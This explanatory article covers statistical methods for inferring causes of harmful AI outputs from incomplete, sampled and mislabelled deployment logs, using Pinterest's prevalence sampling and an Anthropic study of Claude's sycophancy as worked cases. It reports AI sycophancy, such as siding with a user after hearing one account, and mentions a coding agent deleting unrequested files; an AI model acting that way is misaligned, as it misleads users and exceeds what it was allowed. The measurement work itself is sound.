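# Inferring the causes of harmful AI outputs from incomplete and noisy deployment logs

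## What deployment logs record and what a causal claim needs

Deployment logs, also called telemetry, are the records a company keeps while people use its AI model: the requests they send, the outputs they receive, the settings in force, and reactions such as a thumbs-down. Companies use them for billing, finding faults and catching abuse. They are also the obvious place to look for the cause when a model starts to produce harmful outputs. The harm may be plain, as when a coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to touch, or subtler, as with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes.

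Deployment logs are hard to use as evidence about causes. Much of what happened is never logged or is later lost, and automated graders label the rest with some error. Even a perfect log would record only what happened under the model version and settings in use at the time, while a causal claim also concerns what would have happened under different ones. Medicine and the social sciences have faced both problems for decades, and most of the statistical tools for addressing them come from those fields.

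### What a log entry contains

A log entry usually describes one request to a model and the response to it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software telemetry, lists the fields for such an entry, including the requested model, the model that responded, the server address, the temperature (a setting for how random the output is), the reason the model stopped, and an identifier that links the requests in one conversation. The two model names can differ. In the standard's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613", so an analyst who grouped records by the requested name could mix several versions without noticing.

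The standard has fields for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the messages sent and the messages returned, but its default is to record none of them because they are bulky and often private. A log kept on default settings can therefore show that a model produced 180 tokens (word fragments) and stopped normally, but not whether the reply was harmful.

A coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf, leaves a longer record because one prompt can set off many model calls and tool runs. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the telemetry that organisations can export from its coding agent, Claude Code. The entry for a prompt includes its length, but includes its text only if someone turns on text logging. Response entries leave out the model's reasoning. The log includes a tool result only if the tool ran, so when a user refuses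 a command, the log contains the refusal but no result. A count of destructive commands based on results alone would therefore include only those that a person or a rule had allowed.

Investigators also have to check the order of events, because a cause must come before its effect. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts with each new process, so in a resumed session a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first.

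### How records get lost, cut and mislabelled

Conversations can go through several steps of sampling and weighting before researchers have a usable record. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the largest published study of chatbot use, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's logs and drew one message at random from each. A given message in a hundred-message conversation therefore had a hundredth of the chance of selection of a message that was the only one in its conversation. The table they drew from was itself a sample, taken at a rate that varied over time, and they adjusted their weights to match total message volume.

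They also left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may matter little in a study of what people use a chatbot for, but they would matter more in a study of harm, because minors' conversations, banned accounts and deleted chats are among the first places to look for it.

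Chatterji and colleagues kept only the first 5,000 characters of each message, because long inputs can make automated classification less reliable. Engineers call this truncation, but statisticians would call the message censored, because part of it is still on record, and use "truncation" for whole records or periods that are missing. A log is much more useful if it shows where the text was cut. Claude Code cuts long tool outputs at 60 kilobytes by default, and Anthropic attaches a flag and the original length, so an analyst knows how much is missing.

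Redaction removes fields or passages and keeps the rest of the record. In the ChatGPT study, an internal tool stripped personal details from each message before a language model classified it, and no researcher read the messages. Labels produced this way contain errors that are hard to detect. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a different chatbot service, so they measured accuracy on other people's chats. Because many of their categories concern what a user intended, they concede that "we never directly observe the ground truth". Methods exist for correcting results for a grader's error rates, but they require estimates of those rates.

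Few people could check the labels by reading the conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the rules for its most capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for these models from organisations that previously had none, with some exceptions. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled path, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. This protects privacy but can bias checks of the labels. If people mostly read what the classifier flagged, they will find its false alarms far more easily than the harmful chats it missed.

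Some records are also kept longer than others. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that, for consumer chats, the company erases deleted conversations from its storage within 30 days, keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, and keeps data attached to user feedback for five years. A researcher who examines the logs a year later will probably find flagged and rated chats over-represented.

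Recording rules also change over time. Until version 2.1.222, Claude Code attached the name of an external tool server to every request that followed a call to one of the server's tools. Since then it has done so only for requests that use the tool's result. Anthropic warns that dashboards that add up this field "show a step down after you upgrade". This drop can appear even if the agent's behaviour has not changed.

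Practitioners elsewhere report similar troubles. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The report puts participation at over 250, though the attendance figures it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It separates "gaps", meaning areas with too little attention, from "barriers", meaning known obstacles, and the three complaints that matter most for causal work all appear as barriers:

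- "Missing high-quality ground truth datasets": evaluators often have no reliable reference for deciding whether an output is correct, and trusted labels arrive late, cost a lot or never come.
- "Fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure": the parts of one interaction sit in separate systems, and gathering them is difficult.
- "Monitoring may infringe security and privacy": one attendee wanted to know how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner".

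The report lists "Underutilization of telemetry data" among its gaps. Another attendee raised the question of causation, asking, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The organisers worked from notes of these discussions, so the report is a good guide to the obstacles practitioners name, but it does not measure how often each one spoils an analysis.

### Where a cause can sit

Backtracking from a harmful output to its cause requires a list of places to look. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The cause could be at any of six levels, and the logs record much more about some levels than others.

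| Level | Possible cause of the reply | Where a log may show it |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user announced the decision and asked for support | Input messages, if recorded |
| System prompt | A line told the model to be encouraging | System instructions, if recorded |
| Product setting | The product ran the model at a low effort level | Fields for temperature, effort or output limit |
| Serving hardware | Some machines computed the output wrongly | Server address, at best |
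| Model version | New weights made the model more agreeable | Name of the responding model |
| Training signal | Training rewarded replies that users liked | Nowhere in the usage log |

The reply can have causes at more than one of these levels. It may have needed both the user's wording and the new version, in which case changing either one would have prevented it. The training signal can affect replies only through the weights of a model version. If two training changes reached users in the same version, usage logs cannot separate their effects, however many records there are, because every conversation had both changes or neither.

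A model's name also doesn't fully identify the system that produced an output. Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI occasionally updates ChatGPT's weights and system prompt, in addition to moving between named models. An analyst needs the company's dated record of these changes alongside the usage log.

### What a causal effect is

Call the suspected cause the exposure and the behaviour under study the outcome. Take one conversation, *i*, and let the exposure *A* be 1 if the new model version answers and 0 if the old one does. Write Y*ᵢ*(1) for the outcome that would follow with the new version and Y*ᵢ*(0) for the outcome with the old, each counting 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. The causal effect of the new version on that conversation is

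Y*ᵢ*(1) − Y*ᵢ*(0).

Only one version answered, so the log holds at most one of the two terms. AI companies have an advantage over doctors here, because they can send a stored prompt to the old version. This requires the full text, which a default log omits, and many repeats, since a model's output varies from run to run. It also works poorly beyond the first reply, because a user who had received a different answer would have written a different next message.

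So most studies aim at an average, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over a stated population of conversations. This is the estimand, the exact quantity the study tries to learn. What the log supplies directly is a different thing, the rate of harm among conversations that got the new version minus the rate among those that got the old. The two quantities are related as follows:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1] + { E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0] }

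The first term on the right is the average effect among conversations that got the new version. The term in braces is the bias, which is how much the two groups of conversations would have differed if the old version had answered all of them. In a randomised experiment, the bias is zero on average because chance decides which version answers. With ordinary logs, the analyst has to either argue that the bias is zero or remove it.

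The usual source of this bias is a confounder, a variable that influences both exposure and outcome. Suppose a company routes most personal-advice chats to its new version and most coding chats to the old one. Advice chats go wrong 10% of the time and coding chats 1% of the time, whichever version answers.

| | New version: harmful / all | Old version: harmful / all |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 80 / 800 (10%) | 20 / 200 (10%) |
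| Coding | 2 / 200 (1%) | 8 / 800 (1%) |
| All chats | 82 / 1,000 (8.2%) | 28 / 1,000 (2.8%) |

Within each topic, the two versions have the same rate of harm, so the new version's true effect is zero. In the bottom row, the new version's rate is nearly three times the old one's, and the whole difference of 5.4 points is bias. Comparing the versions within each topic and then averaging with the same topic weights for both removes this bias. With equal weights on advice and coding, the rate is 5.5% for each version.

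That repair works only under conditions that logs often don't meet. The analyst must have a record of the topic and every other confounder, and redaction may have removed exactly those fields. Both versions must have answered some chats in every topic. If all the advice chats had gone to the new version, the analyst would have nothing to compare them with. The exposure must also stay the same throughout the logs. If the company quietly updated the weights behind the name "new version" halfway through, there is no single Y(1) to estimate.

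More adjustment is not always better, because of a second kind of variable.

A collider is a variable that two others influence, such as a safety flag that either a risky request or a faulty model version can trigger. Restricting an analysis to one value of a collider, for instance by studying only flagged chats, can create an association between its two causes even if neither affects the other.

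### Why the reason for a gap matters

Hidden differences are also a concern when records are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing, and the three classes of missing data now in use go back to that paper.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of being missing does not depend on any of the values, seen or unseen. For example, a storage fault might wipe one record in a hundred, whatever the record contains. The remaining records are then a smaller but fair sample.

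Data are confusingly called "missing at random" if the chance of being missing depends only on recorded information. Suppose a company keeps a random 10% of chats from its website and 1% from its phone app, and records each chat's platform. Phone chats are under-represented, but the chats kept from each platform are a fair sample of that platform, so weighting each phone chat ten times as heavily as each website chat corrects the imbalance.

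*MCAR, MAR, MNAR* defines data as missing not at random if missingness still depends on the missing values after accounting for everything observed. This happens when users delete a chat because a reply hurt or embarrassed them, since the deletion removes the harmful reply that prompted it.

Most simple fixes, such as analysing whatever is left, require data in the first class, a condition that *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes as often unrealistic. The class depends on which fields survive as well as on how records went missing. If someone redacts the platform field in the second example, and phone users get more harmful replies than website users, the same sampling rule leaves data missing not at random.

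Nobody can distinguish the last two classes using the logged data alone. Suppose users have deleted 400 of 1,000 chats, and graders find 60 harmful chats among the 600 that remain. If users deleted chats without regard to harm, 40 of the deleted chats were harmful, the overall rate is 10%, and users deleted 40% of both harmful and harmless chats. But if 200 of the deleted chats were harmful, the overall rate is 26%, and users deleted 77% of harmful chats and 27% of harmless ones. Both cases leave the same log, with 60 harmful chats, 540 harmless ones and 400 blanks.

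More fields or a more sophisticated model would not remove the difficulty. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any not-at-random model fitted to the observed data, some at-random model fits equally well. The two models can predict different missing values, and no one can check those predictions.

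Information from outside the log can help. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends collecting more data on why values are missing, or running what-if analyses to see how much the answer changes. In the example, the answer could range from 6% if no deleted chat was harmful to 46% if all were. Such bounds are well suited to data on user feedback, as are selection models, which replace the bounds with an explicit assumption about deletion.

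### How many records a comparison needs

Harmful outputs are usually rare, so chance alone can make two versions look different or hide a real difference. For comparing two proportions, p1 and p2, the standard formula for the number of records in each group is

n per group = 7.84 × (p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)) / (p1−p2)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the versions do not differ. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a true difference of the stated size. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many records.

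To detect a rise in the harmful share from 1% to 1.2%, a company needs about 42,600 conversations per version. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%, it needs about 430,700. These figures assume correct labels and independent conversations, but conversations from the same user tend to resemble each other. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many.

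According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a large company can often reach such sample sizes. But the formula accounts only for chance. For the false effect in the routing example, 8.2% against 2.8%, it gives a required sample of 276 conversations per version. With a million per version, the analyst would get the same wrong answer with a much narrower margin of error.

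## Sampled logs: a content platform's daily measure of policy violations

A person or model has to label log entries before anyone can measure how common a harm is, and even a large company can afford to label only a fraction of them. If the harm is rare, a purely random sample will contain hardly any cases. The alternative is to sample more heavily where harm is likely and then correct for the oversampling. That correction requires each entry's inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample.

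Pinterest, a platform where people post and save images and videos, has built a system on this principle. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the system has run daily for over a year. It measures content that people post rather than the outputs of an AI model, but an AI company with a large store of conversations faces the same sampling problem.

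### How Pinterest chooses what to label

The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. If C is the number of views an item received, and Y is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not, prevalence is the sum of C × Y over all items divided by the sum of C. A violating item that nobody saw therefore adds nothing. User reports would be simpler to count, but many people don't report the violating content they see, and some were looking for it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports.

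Each item gets a sampling weight

w = C × (s + ε),

where s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models and ε is a small constant that leaves every item some chance of selection. An item without a score gets a stand-in, such as the day's median. The chance of picking an item on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

The score affects only which items the system examines, and the estimate then undoes its influence by dividing by p:

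estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p),

with both sums running over the sampled items. Take two items with equal views and scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The higher-scoring item is about nine times as likely to enter the sample, and counts about a ninth as much once there.

Under this design, a poor risk score should make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. Dobi and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by making the score worse at separating violations from harmless items. Bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the 95% interval widened by up to 63%. In production, across three policy areas, samples guided by the score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size guided by views alone.

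### Why the weights give the right answer

Pinterest's formula is a relative of an estimator that Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed for samples with unequal inclusion probabilities. Suppose a company wants the total number of harmful conversations, T = Σyᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if conversation *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let πᵢ be the conversation's inclusion probability, and let δᵢ be 1 if it enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The estimator is

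T̂ = Σ δᵢyᵢ / πᵢ.

Only δᵢ is random here, and its average value is πᵢ. So the average of the estimator over all possible samples is

E[T̂] = Σ πᵢyᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T.

The probabilities cancel as long as every harmful conversation has a nonzero probability of being sampled. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, encourage the natural reading of the weight 1/πᵢ as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents.

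Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and the company can label 10,000. A uniform sample would contain one harmful conversation on average, and 37% of the time it would contain none. Now suppose a risk score flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones. The company labels 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest.

| | High-risk group | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
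| Harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Labelled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight | 2 | 198 |
| Harmful conversations expected in sample | 40 | 0.1 |
| Expected contribution to the estimate | 80 | 20 |

The expected estimate is correct at 100, but few samples give an estimate close to that. About nine in ten samples contain no harmful conversation from outside the high-risk group, and they give estimates of around 80. A single such conversation adds 198, which raises the estimate to around 278.

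So although the company finds about 40 times as many harmful conversations, the standard error of its estimate falls only from about 100 to 63. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 harmful conversations that the risk score missed. The best possible split of the labels, roughly 1,700 from the high-risk group and 8,300 from the rest, would lower the standard error only to about 52. The 40 cases are still useful to anyone reading harmful conversations to look for a common cause.

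Sampling a fixed number from each group also gives some protection against a bad score. For this reason, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines fixed groups with risk-weighted sampling within each group.

AI companies could use such designs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took uniform samples of ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI and had an unreleased model write the next reply, using the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. For future versions, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it.

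### Labels, accuracy and cost

At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled items. It receives the images or video frames, the accompanying text and a policy description reviewed by specialists, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before launching a new measure, Pinterest tests the labels against a "gold set" labelled by its policy experts and against majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, it continues to send some of the sampled items to human reviewers. Because those items come from the same probability sampling design, the company can estimate labelling error rates for the content users view.

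On the gold sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of non-expert human reviewers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct, was within about 0.5% of theirs. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report that language models performed about as well as a single non-expert reviewer but worse than specialists.

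The choice of grading model also matters. In one policy area, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 caught was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. If a company switched graders between two months, its measured level of harm could change even if the actual level had not.

When violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed violations do. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the grader catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true rate. Tian and colleagues' gold set for adult content has similar numbers of violating and harmless items, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee a good estimate from real traffic. Pinterest corrects its published figure for grader errors only when they become large enough to matter.

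Dobi and colleagues report that a thousand labels cost about 95% less than with human review and arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. Pinterest can therefore measure daily what it used to measure monthly or quarterly.

The company keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't see most of the intervals. Dobi and colleagues instead give the smallest weekly change that the system can reliably detect, which is 5% to 6.5% of the average level, using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. By their planning formula, this implies daily 95% intervals of roughly plus or minus 7% to 9% of the level. A companion paper, *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), gives some intervals. For one unnamed category, it reports a prevalence of 3.61%, with an interval from 3.40% to 3.82%.

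These intervals account only for sampling error. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, grading quality and shifts in topic move the daily figure more than sampling error does, and more labels would not help with either.

### From prevalence to causes

One daily sample can give Pinterest separate figures by country, part of the app or age of content. This helps to locate a problem, but the groups differ in many ways, so a gap between their figures isn't enough to identify its cause.

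Xu and colleagues come closer to identifying causes by measuring prevalence within randomised experiments. When Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for the category above, prevalence was 2.91% in the treated group and 3.61% in the control group. When it changed the icon for hiding or reporting content, prevalence did not differ significantly between the two groups, as expected.

Labelling a fresh sample for every experiment would cost too much, so Pinterest usually sorts items into bands by risk score, estimates once what share of each band belongs to the category, and applies those shares to every experiment. This method estimated the effect of the filter at 1.03 percentage points, compared with 0.70 from direct labelling. It assumes that each band's share is the same in every arm, but an intervention can change that share.

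### Logs kept because something went wrong

Often nobody planned an experiment, and most of the surviving logs are ones that a safety system flagged. This can happen when a company stores flagged chats longer than others. Such sampling is outcome-dependent, because a record's chance of being kept depends on the outcome being studied.

Epidemiologists do this on purpose in case-control studies. They sample people who have a disease at a much higher rate than people who don't, then compare how many in each group had the suspected exposure. The same comparison works for model versions. Suppose each of two versions handled 100,000 conversations, and the company kept 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

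| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all | 300 | 100 |
| Harmless, all | 99,700 | 99,900 |
| Harmful, kept | 270 | 90 |
| Harmless, kept | 997 | 999 |

The odds of harm are the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of harmless ones, and the odds ratio is the new version's odds divided by the old version's. In the full data it is (300 × 99,900) / (100 × 99,700), or 3.01. In the kept data it is (270 × 999) / (90 × 997), which is also 3.01. The rates at which harmful and harmless conversations are kept, 0.9 and 0.01, each appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This requires selection to be independent of exposure, as Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*. Here, the company must keep harmful conversations at the same rate for both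 versions, and must also keep harmless ones at the same rate for both.

The sampling does not preserve the risk difference. The true rate of harm is 0.3% for the new version and 0.1% for the old one, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. In the kept data, the rates are 21.3% and 8.3%, a difference of 13 points. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) notes that outcome-dependent samples do not by themselves identify the risk difference or the risk ratio. If the inclusion probabilities are known, the analyst can recover both by weighting each harmful record by 1/0.9 and each harmless one by 100.

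This matters for decisions because an odds ratio of 3 could mean a rise from one harmful reply in a million to three in a million, or from 10% of replies to 25%.

Kerr and colleagues also describe a design that would suit AI companies well, in which the company keeps a small random sample of all its traffic instead of a sample of harmless records. In the example, a 1% sample would contain about 1,000 conversations from each version. Dividing 270/90 by 1,000/1,000 gives 3, which is exactly the risk ratio.

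### When retention depends on the exposure too

The cancellation fails if the suspected cause affects which records survive. A lung cancer study in northern Italy shows by how much. *A regression model for risk difference estimation in population-based case–control studies* (Kovalchik, De Matteis and colleagues, 2013) uses the study's data on 1,537 men and 406 women with the disease and 1,617 men and 499 women without it. The study chose its healthy participants partly by sex, so each healthy man represented about 479 men in the population and each healthy woman about 1,706 women.

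With those weights, the three-year risk was about 2.0 per 1,000 for men and 0.5 per 1,000 for women, and the odds ratio was about 4.2. In the raw counts, most of that difference disappeared and the odds ratio was only 1.17.

Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof of the general rule. Write k for the share of records kept in each cell of the table. Then

odds ratio in kept records = true odds ratio × (k for harmful, new × k for harmless, old) / (k for harmful, old × k for harmless, new).

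Suppose two versions are equally harmful, but the company tuned its classifier on the new one. The company flags and keeps 90% of harmful conversations from the new version and 45% from the old, plus 1% of harmless conversations from each. The correction factor is 2, so the new version appears to double the odds of harm. If the company had instead kept both harmful and harmless conversations from the new version at twice the old version's rate, the factor would be 1 and there would be no bias.

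The error can also hide a real effect. Say the company keeps 10% of harmless conversations from the old version, 40% of harmful conversations from the old version, 40% of harmless conversations from the new version, and 70% of harmful conversations from the new version. The factor is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4), or 0.44. A new version that multiplied the odds of harm by 2.3 would look no worse than the old one.

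Companies that don't know these percentages may still be able to use the direction of the bias. Jiang and Ding prove that the odds ratio in the kept records is no higher than the true one if exposure and outcome both make retention more likely and their joint effect on retention is no greater than the sum of their separate effects. Under those conditions, an analyst who finds an odds ratio above 1 can treat it as a minimum for the true one.

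*Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010) recommends including selection as a variable in the causal diagram, with arrows from everything that affects it. Selection is a collider if both the exposure and the outcome have arrows into it. The paper's diagrams also include other relevant variables, because an odds ratio that sampling leaves unchanged can still reflect confounding, for example if a company routes most personal-advice chats to its new version.

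### Where reweighting fails

To reweight a sample, an analyst needs to know the probability that each item was included. Pinterest sets these probabilities itself and stores the weights with each day's sample. A company that inherits a folder of flagged chats may have no record of the thresholds its classifier used to select them. When users decide what to delete or rate, no one sets the probabilities, so the analyst must estimate them from assumptions about users' behaviour.

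A selection probability of zero is worse, because no weight can restore records that had no chance of being selected. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, business and programming-interface traffic, and conversations with file attachments, among others. They describe their estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic. A log that contains only flagged chats has the same problem for causal work. Unflagged conversations had no chance of being selected, so there is no comparison group, even for an odds ratio.

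Extreme weights can make estimates imprecise even when every sampling probability is known and positive. Dobi and colleagues simulated a design that gave the risk score much more influence by raising it to the fourth power. Violations made up 20% of the sample, against 1.9% under the normal design, but the 95% interval was 2.9 times as wide because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated every estimate. Dobi and colleagues advise oversampling risky items only as much as is needed to find enough violations.

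Large weights also magnify single mistakes. In the earlier example, one wrongly labelled conversation from outside the high-risk group would add 198 to the estimate, when the true value is 100. When Pinterest's measure jumps, the company relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to its experts before accepting that the change is real.

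## Noisy labels: does user pushback make Claude sycophantic?

When an automated grader decides which conversations count as harmful, its mistakes can create, hide or exaggerate a difference between two groups. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that such a grader labelled Claude, the company's chatbot, sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. To conclude that pushback makes Claude sycophantic, an analyst has to show that the true rates differ as well as the labels, and that pushback causes the difference.

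### How Anthropic measured sycophancy

Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a crush.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the guidance conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

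Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, more than in any other domain, and in 15% on average elsewhere. Anthropic thinks pushback leads to sycophancy because Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when a user objects and has told only one side of the story. If about 16% of conversations contain pushback, sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it imply an overall rate of just over 10%, rather than the reported 9%. Rounding could explain the difference if the 15% figure counts small domains as heavily as large ones.

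One of the grader's criteria for sycophancy is whether Claude abandons its position under challenge, which can only happen if the user pushes back. Conversations with pushback therefore have an extra way to be graded sycophantic. That is reasonable for counting how often Claude gives way, but part of the gap between conversations with and without pushback may come from how sycophancy is defined.

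### Correcting for the grader's errors

Let p be the true share of sycophantic conversations and q the share that the grader flags. Sensitivity is the share of sycophantic conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of the others it clears. The flagged conversations are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

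q = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity),

and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and requires a nonzero denominator. If the denominator were zero, the grader would flag sycophantic and harmless conversations equally often, so its labels would contain no information about which were sycophantic.

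The main text of Anthropic's study gives neither error rate for its grader, so the values used from here on are illustrative. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rates are

with pushback: (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.75 = 17.3%

without pushback: (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.75 = 5.3%.

The ratio between the groups rises from 2 to 3.25. False alarms make up about half of the flags in conversations without pushback but less than a quarter in conversations with it, so removing them cuts the rate without pushback by a much larger proportion.

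| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate, pushback | Corrected rate, no pushback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 21.5% | 10.1% | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 17.3% | 5.3% | 3.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 23.6% | 7.3% | 3.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 10 |

Sensitivity has no effect on the ratio, because it appears only in the denominator that both groups share. Specificity has a large effect, and it is hard to measure precisely enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used the same correction for a classifier that judged whether pairs from different reviewers were similar. The classifier correctly classified 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in its test set, a specificity of 0.968, but with so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.99. The same uncertainty about Anthropic's grader would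 put the corrected rate without pushback anywhere from zero to 10%.

### When the grader's errors depend on pushback

Each row of the table uses the same error rates for both groups. Epidemiologists call this nondifferential misclassification, and it multiplies the difference between groups by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the illustrative values, a true difference of 12 points is measured as 12 × 0.75 = 9 points. If analysts could be sure that the error rates were equal, they could therefore treat the measured difference as a minimum for the true one.

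If the error rates depend on the group, the misclassification is differential and can push the result either way. Suppose the grader's specificity is still 0.95 without pushback but only 0.855 with it. The corrected rate with pushback is then

(0.18 + 0.855 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.855 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.655 = 5.3%,

the same as without pushback, and the whole difference has vanished. At a specificity of 0.84 the rate would be 3.1%, and pushback would seem to make Claude less sycophantic.

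A gap in sensitivity would have to be far larger to distort the comparison as much. If the true rate were 17.3% in both groups, the grader would have to catch 80% of sycophantic conversations with pushback and only 28% of those without. False alarms matter more than misses here, as with Pinterest's rare violations, because most conversations are harmless.

Pushback could cause false alarms. If a user points out a real mistake and Claude concedes it, the grader may mislabel the concession as caving in. This error can't occur in a conversation without an objection. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns of a similar problem in its analysis tool's open-ended summaries, which may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The guidance study used a yes-or-no grader, so the warning doesn't apply to it directly, but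 it is a good reason to check.

Labeling errors that differ between groups have reversed a comparison in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade answers to biology questions with known solutions. The answers came from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

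The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each group, with an interval for the difference between groups, before relying on a shared correction. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

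### Using a validation sample

The way to find out how a grader errs is to have people label some of the same conversations. Suppose Anthropic drew 300 conversations at random from each group and trained reviewers read them. With the illustrative error rates, equal in both groups, the results would look like this on average:

| | Pushback | No pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's rate, all conversations | 18% | 9% |
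| Flagged by grader, of 300 | 54 | 27 |
| Sycophantic according to reviewers, of 300 | 52 | 16 |
| Grader's average error | +0.7 points | +3.7 points |
| Corrected rate | 17.3% | 5.3% |

The last two rows use a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named prediction-powered inference in 2023. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, write it as the sum of two averages:

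corrected rate = average grader label over all conversations + average of (human label − grader label) over the validation sample.

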